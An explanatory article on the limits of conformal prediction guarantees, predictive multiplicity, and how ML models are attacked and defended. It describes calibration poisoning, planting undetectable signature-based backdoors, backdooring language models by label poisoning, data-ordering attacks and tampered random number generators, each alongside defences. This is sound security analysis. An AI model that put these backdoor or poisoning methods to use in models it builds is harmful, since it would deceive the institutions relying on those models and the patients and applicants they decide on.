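To see why this works, add the score of the new patient's true disease to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the calibration patients, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. The set contains the true disease exactly when the rank is 90 or lower, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. In general,

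P(set contains the true answer) ≥ ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − a

Ties can only raise the probability. The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the data, but it does need enough calibration cases. With eight patients, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so it is set to infinity and every set contains every disease. A 90% guarantee takes at least 9 cases and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

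The method also works for numerical predictions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. For these predictions, the score is the size of the model's error, and the interval extends above and below the prediction by the threshold.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however the cases are reordered (Vovk, 2012, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*). Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but last year's borrowers and this year's may not be if interest rates have risen in between. The guarantee also applies to the recorded label, which can differ from the true outcome. If creditors fail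 to report some defaults, the prediction sets contain the reported outcome 90% of the time but may contain the true outcome less often.

### Averages over patients and calibration sets

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. Vovk shows that, with probability at least 1 − d over the draw of the calibration set,

coverage ≥ 1 − a − √(ln(1/d) / 2n)

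With 1,000 calibration patients and d = 0.05, coverage is at least 86%. This formula is somewhat pessimistic. A more exact version in the same paper implies that a hospital with 99 calibration patients has about a 6% chance of coverage below 85%.

More calibration data solves that problem, but the 90% coverage is also an average over patients. Suppose coverage is only 40% for the 5% of patients who have a rare condition. Coverage of 92.6% for the other 95% is enough to bring the average to 90%, since 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.926 = 0.90. Barber and colleagues note that coverage could even be zero for patients under 25, as long as it was high enough for older patients to keep the average at 90%.

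A better guarantee would be 90% coverage for each patient, given everything the hospital has recorded about her. Vovk, building on Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − a at almost every individual input, for every data distribution, then each possible answer, however absurd, must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − a. With a = 0.1, sets drawn from ten possible diseases would contain at least nine on average, and a lender's sets would contain both "repay" and "default" at least 80% of the time. For numerical predictions, the intervals would usually be infinitely long.

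The reason is that a finite sample almost never includes anyone exactly like the new patient. Outcomes for people with precisely her combination of age, blood pressure and test results could be different, and the data would look the same. A method that must be right in every such case cannot rule out any outcome. The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur with positive probability, such as answers to three yes-or-no questions, but a detailed medical record may never recur. If similar patients have similar outcomes, coverage for individuals can approach the target as data accumulate, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

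Barber and colleagues examined a compromise that requires 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A hospital can achieve this crudely by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, and so at most 5% of any group that large. This makes the sets very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The requirement is so demanding because it covers every group of that size, including groups that nobody would think to define.

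If the hospital names the groups in advance, it can calculate a separate threshold for each one, using only calibration patients from that group. Vovk proves that each group then gets the target coverage. In the example, coverage for patients with the rare condition would rise from 40% to 90%, though probably with larger sets. A lender could do the same for applicants with short credit files. It could also limit each type of error by calibrating separately on borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. Each group needs enough calibration data of its own, and the guarantee does not extend to groups that were not named.

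A related remedy works for a known distribution shift. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition that requires coverage errors to average to zero when weighted by a function of the input. The right weights give the target coverage in a different population. Suppose 20% of a hospital's calibration patients are over 70, and coverage is 80% for them and 92.5% for everyone else, which averages to 90%. In a new ward where 60% of patients are over 70, coverage would fall to 85%. The hospital can correct this by giving each older calibration patient a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 when it sets the threshold. The hospital must know the new mix of patients, and the relation between symptoms and diseases must be the same in both places.

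### How an attacker breaks the guarantee

An attacker who alters an input makes the new case different from the calibration cases. For example, a fraudulent loan application tailored to the model can't be treated as if it were randomly shuffled among 99 ordinary ones. Its true answer may have a score far above the others, so the rank argument no longer applies. Coverage could be 90% for ordinary applications and zero for tailored ones.

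Attackers can also try to enlarge the prediction sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that makes wrong answers look about as plausible as the true one. The attacker does not need to know the threshold or the target coverage. The true answer may stay in the set, but a doctor learns nothing from a set that contains every disease.

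Poisoning the calibration data can be just as effective. Suppose an attacker adds 11 mislabelled patients to the hospital's 99, all with scores close to 1. The threshold is now the 100th of 110 scores, which is one of the attacker's, and nearly every set will contain every disease. If the attacker instead removes the ten patients with the highest scores, the threshold drops from the 90th of the original scores to the 81st, and coverage falls to about 81%.

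Poisoned training data are a smaller threat to average coverage. The hospital calibrates after training, so even a badly poisoned model meets the coverage target, though with larger prediction sets. But an attacker who knows the calibration cases can train the model to behave differently on them than on new patients, as Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*. A hospital that buys a model should therefore keep its calibration cases secret from the supplier.

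### Guarantees against altered inputs

The simplest repair is to attack the calibration cases as well. If the hospital alters them in the same way and to the same degree as the attacker alters new cases, the two sets become exchangeable again. But the hospital seldom knows how strong the attack will be. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, therefore accept coverage within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%, and calculate which attack strengths keep it there. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves this range of strengths upwards without widening it. The result is an approximation for small changes and smoothly varying scores, not a worst-case guarantee, and an attacker might use a method that the hospital did not imitate.

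Randomised smoothing can provide a worst-case guarantee. The hospital adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and averages the probabilities. A small change to the input hardly affects the average, because the noisy copies before and after the change largely overlap. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move the input by a distance of at most r, then an answer's smoothed probability g satisfies

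Φ⁻¹(g after attack) ≥ Φ⁻¹(g before attack) − r/σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The hospital calibrates with smoothed probabilities and then lowers the cut-off by the most an attacker could achieve.

Suppose ordinary calibration includes diseases with a smoothed probability of at least 0.15, and the attacker can move the input by half of σ. A disease that had 0.15 before the attack will still have at least 0.06, so the hospital must include every disease above 0.06. A patient with smoothed probabilities of 0.72, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07 now gets a set of four diseases instead of one. The hospital can choose a larger σ to reduce the correction, but more noise makes the model less accurate.

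The same logic applies to other worst-case bounds on the scores. Bao and colleagues describe one method that uses neural network verification software to bound how much any permitted change can affect the scores. The set then includes every answer whose score could have been below the threshold before an attack. Another method bounds how far the scores can move when someone has altered either the new input or the calibration data. Bao and colleagues conclude that existing methods either make the sets too large or fail against other types and sizes of attack.

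All these guarantees require a limit on how far the attacker can change the input, but an attacker need not respect that limit. For a medical image, one can measure the change in pixels. For a loan application, it is not obvious how to measure it, since a small edit such as changing an employer's name might change the model's input a lot. Smoothing also assumes that the noise is truly random, which an attacker with access to the random number generator could prevent.

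### Guarantees against poisoned data

Scholten and Günnemann protect against poisoning by dividing the data so that no single record has much influence. They use a fixed calculation on each training record to assign it to one of many parts, and train a separate classifier on each part. A poisoned record then affects only one classifier. The share of classifiers that vote for an answer determines its score. They divide the calibration data in the same way, build one prediction set from each part, and keep an answer if enough of the sets contain it.

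With 22 calibration parts and a target of 90%, the rule keeps an answer that appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets. If all 22 contain it, four poisoned records can remove it from at most four sets, so the rule still keeps it. With five poisoned records, the proof no longer guarantees that any answer stays. Adding an answer is harder. For example, one that appears in only two sets would have to appear in 16 more.

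Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 1,000 pictures for calibration and 9,000 for testing. A set of answers counted as protected if no attack within the stated limit could remove an answer from it.

| Data the attacker can poison | Coverage without attack | Average set size | Poisoned records | Sets protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
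| Training | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 92% | 3.41 | 3 in each | over 31% |

Protecting the calibration data barely increased the average set size, which is below 1 because some sets were empty. Protecting the training data more than tripled the size of the sets, but a handful of poisoned pictures could still, in principle, have removed an answer from up to two-thirds of them. These are worst-case figures, and a real attacker might do much less damage. However, the limit is on the number of records, and a data supplier could easily corrupt more than four. The method also loses accuracy on harder datasets, because each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data.

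The protection is relative to the set that clean data would have produced, so if that set missed the true disease, it can remain wrong and still count as protected. The rule for combining sets also assumes that their errors are independent, although all the sets are for the same picture. Coverage on clean data still stayed above 90% in these tests.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that trains a model has much more power than the attackers discussed so far, who could alter inputs or records. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires such a company to build its loan model. The bank tests the model on loan records it held back from training and finds that its accuracy is good. The company then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the requested loan amount so that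 the model approves them.

In the definition used by Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest company produces a model together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input very slightly to get the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues use two constructions to prove that such backdoors exist.

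The first construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The company adds a signature check to the model. Part of each application serves as the message and another part, such as those last digits, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision. Forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so the bank could test the model for years without finding an application that passes the check. The second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training begins with. These numbers look ordinary but share a hidden pattern, and adding the key to an input reverses the model's answer.

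| | Signature check | Hidden pattern in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices are hard to solve |
| Models covered | Any | Networks with one layer of random cosine features |
| What the bank may examine | The model's answers to its queries | All weights, the training data and the random numbers |
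| Weakness | Someone who reads the code might notice the check | Seeing how one input was altered reveals the key |

The premises are unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones, so a bank should not assume they are false. A more important limitation is that the stronger result applies only to shallow networks whose first layer stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks undergo. The signature-check backdoor can survive it, because they show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, changes nothing.

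The theorem also implies that no efficient test of a finished model can reliably accept robust models and reject backdoored ones. Even if a training method produced models whose answers never changed after a small change to the input, a dishonest trainer could produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from these, but for which every input has a nearby version that reverses the decision.

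Randomised smoothing only partly protects against a malicious trainer. It limits the effect of small changes to an input, regardless of who trained the model. But a trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that requires a larger change. The trainer can also make the model wrong on every input close to a chosen applicant's, so that the average over noisy copies is wrong too.

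An attacker who can only poison labels has less power. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on poisoned data teaches a model the rule for recognising a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the rule by running the same training procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was based on one secret position in the input. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

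This gives a bank limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a bank that has never noticed an attack has no such examples. The proof also assumes that the secret enters only through the labels, so it does not apply to a supplier who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, replied to the 2022 result by showing that some backdoors can be removed without first being detected. They define a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among equally accurate models. Predictive multiplicity gives a dishonest engineer the freedom to make such a choice. Their defence replaces the attacker's choice with one the attacker cannot influence.

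The idea comes from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs. Someone who wants x + y can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. All three questions look random, so an error planted at x + y is unlikely to affect them. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 45%, so if she repeats the process many times, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

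A similar method works for a prediction that is close to a linear function of the inputs. To score a suspicious application, the bank picks two random points on a straight line through it, chosen so that each point alone looks like an ordinary application. It gets the model's predictions for those two points and extrapolates along the line to estimate the score of the suspicious application. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The supplier cannot corrupt the predictions for most ordinary applications, because the bank would notice the poor accuracy. The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features.

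However, the method makes severe assumptions. The true outcomes must be close to linear, and every combination of features within the permitted range must be equally likely, which is never true of real applicants. Errors also grow when the bank extends the line. In the basic version, guaranteeing accuracy to within δ requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most cases, where n here is the number of features. With 20 features, guaranteeing a credit score to within 10 points would require a model that is usually accurate to within 0.025 points. In a refined version, errors grow less if the noise in the true outcomes is harmless.

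Goldwasser and colleagues give another method for yes-or-no features, which works when the true relationship resembles a shallow decision tree. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of features matter, then estimates their effects from fresh data. They also show that no method that works for every kind of data can use fewer resources than training a new model. Training a new model is probably the more realistic defence for most banks.

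### From a proof to a deployed system

Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true outcome, can be higher than the share of correct decisions. Suppose a lender applies conformal prediction to 1,000 applications and gets coverage of exactly 90%. In 400 cases the set contains both "repay" and "default", and the lender passes these to its loan officers. A set with both answers cannot be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 600 cases that the model decides alone, an error rate of 17%.

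An institution can check some assumptions after deployment. If a hospital learns the true diagnoses of 1,000 later patients and finds that only 850 of the prediction sets contained them, it has strong evidence that the new patients differ from the calibration patients. This check is harder for a lender, because defaults can take years to appear and there is no repayment outcome for refused applicants. Good average coverage also would not rule out an attack on a few cases.

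However, no amount of past data can confirm the assumed limits on the attacker. A hospital cannot use a proof that tolerates four poisoned records to find out whether an insider has altered five. The proof does show what the hospital must control, in this case who can write to the calibration data and how many records each person can change.

The impossibility results show that testing a finished model cannot exclude a backdoor, so a bank has to control how the model is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could give a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers, or require proof that they were drawn fairly, because their second construction follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Producing such proofs takes considerably more computation than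 training the model. The proofs are also much less help when the bank hires the supplier for its expertise, since there may be no agreed procedure to check.

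## Retraining experiments and attacks on randomness

Researchers measure predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models, by training the same model many times. They change one thing at a time, such as the random starting values, the sample of training data or the order of the data, and count how many individual decisions change while accuracy stays level. A computer usually calculates its "random" numbers from one starting number, the seed, so changing the seed is enough to produce a different model. If the choice of seed can change who gets a loan, anyone who controls the seed can influence that decision.

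### What equal accuracy leaves open

Suppose two loan models are each right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on every case, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. If they make ten different mistakes each, they disagree on 20 cases. In general,

disagreement = error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2 − 2 × share of cases both get wrong

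so two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of cases. With four shared mistakes, they disagree on 12%.

Ten models with 90% accuracy could each be wrong about a different tenth of the applicants. Any two of them would disagree on only 20% of cases, but for every applicant, one model would disagree with the other nine. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the bank replaced its model with one equally good competitor, which is 20% here. Ambiguity is the share of applicants for whom at least one competitor would decide differently, which is 100% here. Ambiguity can rise but not fall as researchers train more models, so the figure means little unless the number of models is also reported.

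It also depends on which models count as equally good. Researchers call this group the Rashomon set, and often define it as all models whose error L on held-out data is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error L*:

L ≤ (1 + ε) × L*

### Medical models that differ only in their seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought the problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source, though these models may behave differently on data from other sources. Underspecification makes models from an identical procedure fail in different ways, whereas misleading training data alone should make every retrained model fail in the same way.

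One of their cases was a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random values used to start the last training stage. Performance varied more between versions on photographs from a camera type that was not in the training data than on the ordinary test. There were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that changed its camera might therefore get reliable confidence figures from one version and misleading ones from another, and it could not have used the ordinary test to tell which version was reliable.

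The evidence on skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy for particular skin types varied more across ten versions of the model than overall accuracy did, but for most skin types sampling noise could explain the variation.

In the third medical case, models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, with five seeds for each of three network designs, and all did about equally well on the ordinary test. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both features partly reflect hospital routine, since most patients have a standard blood test in the morning and closely watched patients have extra ones. Performance fell by different amounts for different models. In two models that differed only in their seed,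 the changes moved many risk scores across the alarm threshold, but mostly for different patients or at different times in each model.

A model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, although D'Amour and colleagues describe this result as preliminary. It suggests that engineers can sometimes remove a model's dependence on hospital routine without losing accuracy, if they think to test for it.

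### How many people get a different answer

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five collections of medical images. For each combination of collection and network design, they trained 50 versions that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The 50 versions of one design disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images, while those of another design disagreed on 50% of breast ultrasound images.

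The ultrasound figure needs some care because an image counts even if only one version in 50 disagrees. The collection had only 546 training images and 156 test images, so the main statistical test could not distinguish an error rate of 7.1% from one just under 17.9%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from versions that really were worse. A stricter test, which compared versions image by image, could not distinguish 59% of the other versions from the best one. With so few test images, the hospital still cannot reliably identify the better versions.

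Models that make more errors also tend to disagree with each other more. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, under certain calibration conditions, two models trained from different seeds disagree about as often as either is wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would then disagree on roughly 10% of cases, halfway between the possible extremes of 0% and 20%. When a larger network improved accuracy on eye scans and ultrasound, versions trained from different seeds also agreed more. On chest X-rays, the larger network left average accuracy almost unchanged but altered the level of agreement for 13.4% of images. A hospital that upgraded its model could therefore see the same accuracy while different patients received unstable diagnoses.

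The effects of retraining also depend on which source of randomness is varied. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 models for each source they studied. Varying the starting values often left fewer models within the accuracy tolerance than varying the data order, but those models disagreed more. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions are in doubt. They used standard benchmarks such as handwritten digits, so the result may not carry over to loans or diagnoses.

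In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models for estimating whether prison inmates will reoffend agreed substantially more than in the theoretical worst case. This is more reassuring than the result from Lockfisch and colleagues. The type of model may explain part of the difference, since Singh and Castillo used interpretable models and Lockfisch and colleagues used large neural networks.

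An institution can measure ambiguity for its own model without training thousands of others. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found in experiments on US employment data that a small set of models estimated ambiguity well, as long as the models varied in both their training data and their settings. Small sets also came close when compared with about two million decision trees.

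### Arbitrary decisions or room for a fairer model

One response is that a decision that depends on the seed is arbitrary, so the institution should not let one model make it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe a lender's position when its model refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would approve. It also reports earlier findings that predictions vary most near the boundary between approval and refusal, and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

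The simplest remedy is to abstain when models disagree. In the example with four shared mistakes, the two models would decide the 88 cases they agree on and get four wrong, an error rate of 4.5% instead of 10%. Loan officers would review the other 12. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a similar rule with two, five and ten models. The rule generally improved accuracy and stability on the cases the models answered, though some ultrasound results became less stable. It could not flag the X-rays that all the models got wrong.

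Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A lender that copied this rule would approve any applicant whom at least one model approves, and would probably have more defaults. Another method, Reconcile, finds groups of cases on which two models disagree, compares their predictions with the recorded outcomes, and corrects whichever model is further off. It repeats this until the two models agree on almost all cases.

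The other response is that an institution should use its freedom to choose a fairer model. Suppose two loan models each make ten mistakes in 100 cases, all wrongful refusals. The first wrongly refuses two people from group A and eight from group B, and the second wrongly refuses five from each. The lender can choose the second model without losing accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a search will almost certainly find a model less discriminatory than a typical starting one, though finding the least discriminatory model is hard. Sceptics object that such a search might never end, since the next training run could always produce a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) responds with a statistical procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough.

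A fairer result on one test set may also be luck. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites evidence that measures of fairness between groups vary substantially from one training run to the next. Suppose 50 models all have a true approval gap of 5 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest measured gap would be about 2.75 points on average, although that model is no fairer than the rest. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on new applicants.

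Models that make the same predictions can still rely on different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a credit-scoring study in which two models gave identical predictions for every case, but gender influenced one while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

A lender could use both responses, choosing among accurate models by a published fairness rule and sending applications to an officer when the remaining candidates disagree. Choosing by a stated rule also has an advantage over averaging. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average may include models that work badly in new conditions, so it will not necessarily do better than one carefully chosen model.

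### Choosing a model for the decision it gives

A lender that can choose a fairer model can also choose one that refuses a particular customer. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used public data to test two ways of choosing a model that refuses a particular customer. The data included about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and records of 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank.

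The cruder attack is to edit the finished model. For example, a loan model might add up values from two decision trees. Applicants A and B share a branch of the first tree, and C is on the other. A and C share a branch of the second tree, and B is on the other. An attacker can raise only A's score by adding 0.5 to both of A's branches and subtracting 0.5 from the other two. A's score rises by 1, while the changes cancel for B and C. A later applicant who shares neither branch with A would lose 1 point, but the test data includes no such applicant.

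Chou and colleagues prove that such an edit is possible for any scored case if the model is flexible enough, roughly meaning it has at least as many adjustable values as there are distinct cases. In both credit datasets, they could reverse the decision for any person in the validation data while keeping the Brier score within 1% of the reference model's. They could also push the probability as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1 for 99.9% of the home-equity applicants, but for only 30% of the German ones. The German validation set had about 200 people, compared with 2,000 in the home-equity set, so altering one prediction probably changed the Brier score too much. These figures measure how far someone could change predictions deliberately, not how often chance changes a credit decision.

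The subtler method is to train many plausible models and keep one that gives the desired answer. This reversed fewer decisions, though still a large share, and it is harder to detect. An auditor who reran the code on the original data would get a different result if the model had been edited, but the same result if it had been picked from many genuine training runs. To rule that out, the lender would have to commit to its search plan before training. Reconcile does not fully solve the problem, because it favoured the manipulator more often when the competing model was chosen deliberately than when it was chosen at random.

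### Reordering unaltered training data

An outsider may be able to steer training by changing only the order of the data. Most neural networks learn from small batches of cases, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model to reduce its error on that batch. Suppose a model has one adjustable value that starts at 0. Batch A moves it halfway from its current value to 10, and batch B moves it halfway to 0. The value goes to 5 and then 2.5 if A comes first, but stays at 0 and then goes to 5 if B does.

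Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, express the effect of one pass through the data approximately as

w_end ≈ w_start − η Σ g_j + η² Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

where w stands for the model's adjustable values, η is the step size, g_j is the slope of the error on batch j at the start, and H_j is its curvature. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batches came earlier, and an attacker can exploit it.

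The attacker could not see the model, so it trained a small substitute on the same data, ranked the cases by the substitute's errors, and then reordered them. The table gives test accuracy for four ways of reordering.

| Data | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Individual cases moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
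| AGNews (news articles) | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The lowest accuracy scores on images overstate how well the attacked models performed, because they come from the first training pass, when the attacker was still collecting data. Accuracy then fell to about the level of guessing. The news classifier was much less vulnerable, and reordering whole batches did not harm it.

A bank would notice a model that only guesses, so a backdoor is more dangerous. To plant one, the attacker selects genuine training examples whose combined effect on the model resembles that of altered ones. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when they could not, compared with 99% for a backdoor planted with altered images. Results varied considerably between runs.

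Inspecting the data for poisoning would not reveal this attack, because every record is genuine and correctly labelled. A proof of robustness to four altered records does not help either, since the attacker alters none. But the attacker needs access to the training system, such as the storage software or the program that draws the batches. A bank could record the order in which the model received the data and compare it with the order that the seed should have produced.

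### Compromised random numbers

Randomness also matters after training. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, can certify that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. That size is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that receive the most common and second most common answers. With shares of 0.90 and 0.10, R is 1.28σ. If faulty noise stays too close to the original input, the shares might appear to be 0.99 and 0.01, and R would rise to 2.33σ. A hospital would then believe that a scan was safe against changes almost twice as large as the true limit.

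Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) produced such false certificates in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. They first replaced the normally distributed noise with noise from a different distribution, which was fairly easy to detect. They then changed the random number generator itself, altering one bit in every 64. This made the robustness estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency. Those tests check the stream of bits, while smoothing depends on the normally distributed numbers that the software calculates from it.

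In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined how widely used machine-learning software generates random numbers. They found no common policy. Keras used a fixed piece of text as its default seed, PyTorch used the system time on 32-bit Windows, and JAX left the seed to the user. None of the frameworks they studied ran a full set of statistical tests on its generators or reported results from such tests.

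A predictable seed lets engineers reproduce their results, but it is a serious fault when the random numbers must stay secret, as in differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual people's data. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a model across many participants, took the seed for some of this noise from the server's clock. An attacker who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million possible seeds to try, and can subtract the noise after finding the right one.

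Prabhu and colleagues also built a defence, RNGGuard. It first scans a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces unsafe calls with versions that use a secure seed, and a cryptographic generator where privacy requires one. In a second mode, it also tests samples of 100 numbers against the distribution they should follow and issues a warning if they deviate. They measured the time for one pass through CIFAR-10 with a small network:

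| Protection | Ordinary training | Training with privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 s | 55 s |
| Secure replacements only | 22 s | 16.5% longer |
| Statistical tests, training waits for results | 132 s | 571 s |
| Statistical tests alongside training | not given | 374 s |
| Tests on every tenth sequence, alongside training | not given | 108 s |

In a separate measurement in the same paper, statistical tests added 650% to the time for private training, less than the 571 seconds in the table implies. On either figure, secure replacements are practical for most institutions, but constant testing probably is not. Testing every tenth sequence roughly doubles the training time but leaves most of the numbers unexamined.

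There is less evidence that RNGGuard stops attacks. Prabhu and colleagues showed that it detected and reversed one attack, which drew a network's starting values from the wrong distribution. That is a much cruder change than altering one bit in 64. RNGGuard relies on the operating system for its secure seeds, so it would not help if an attacker controlled that system. It also would not protect a bank from a dishonest supplier, who could train the model without it.

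The attacks on data order and random numbers are laboratory demonstrations. The real cases that Dahiya and colleagues and Prabhu and colleagues cite come from cryptography. The best known is Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard and that researchers suspected of containing a backdoor. The security company RSA nevertheless made it the default in one of its encryption libraries. Neither paper documents such an attack on a learned model used by a hospital, school or bank. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because an institution that checks only accuracy and the training records would probably not notice one.

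## Attack experiments that change a model's confidence

In experiments, attacks on a model's confidence worked very well on image classifiers, often without changing any of the model's answers. They worked less well on language models. Some defences reduce the damage, but researchers have seldom tested them against an attacker trying to defeat them.

### Uncertainty as an alarm

Researchers first hoped that a model's uncertainty would expose evasion attacks. To turn a refusal into an approval, an attacker has to move the input across the boundary between the two answers, where a model's confidence tends to be low. A system that abstained when confidence was low might therefore catch the altered inputs.

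*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work on using a model's uncertainty to detect attacks. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues measured how much a network's predictions varied under dropout sampling. A threshold on this variance caught 96% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. That same year, Carlini and Wagner built an attack that both changed the answer and reduced the variance. It got past the defence 98% of the time, although it had to alter the pictures much more. Grosse and colleagues later designed an attack that aims for over 95% confidence in a wrong answer, with no more uncertainty than the original input had.

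The defence failed because an attack raises uncertainty only temporarily. Ledda and colleagues observed that the variance rises until the answer changes and then falls. Suppose someone gradually alters a loan application that a model would refuse. At first, every dropout run returns "refuse". Near the boundary, some return "approve", and this disagreement triggers the alarm. If the attacker keeps altering the application until every run returns "approve", the disagreement disappears. The 96% figure came from attacks that did not need to go that far.

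### Confidence without a change of answer

In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv dropped the aim of causing wrong answers altogether. Their attacker lowers the model's confidence when it is right and raises it when it is wrong. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, write the aim as a search for a small change δ to an input x:

minimise γ × p(x + δ), with the predicted answer unchanged

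where p is the confidence in the predicted answer, and γ is 1 if that answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The size of δ must stay below a limit ε, so that a person would not notice the change. The attacker has to know the right answers.

The loan model with a threshold of 0.80 makes 172 errors in 1,000 decisions. A perfect attack of this kind would push its confidence below the threshold for all 828 correct decisions and above it for all 172 wrong ones. The model would then decide 172 applications alone and get every one wrong, while loan officers reviewed the 828 it had got right. Its accuracy would still be 82.8%, though the officers might notice that their queue had doubled.

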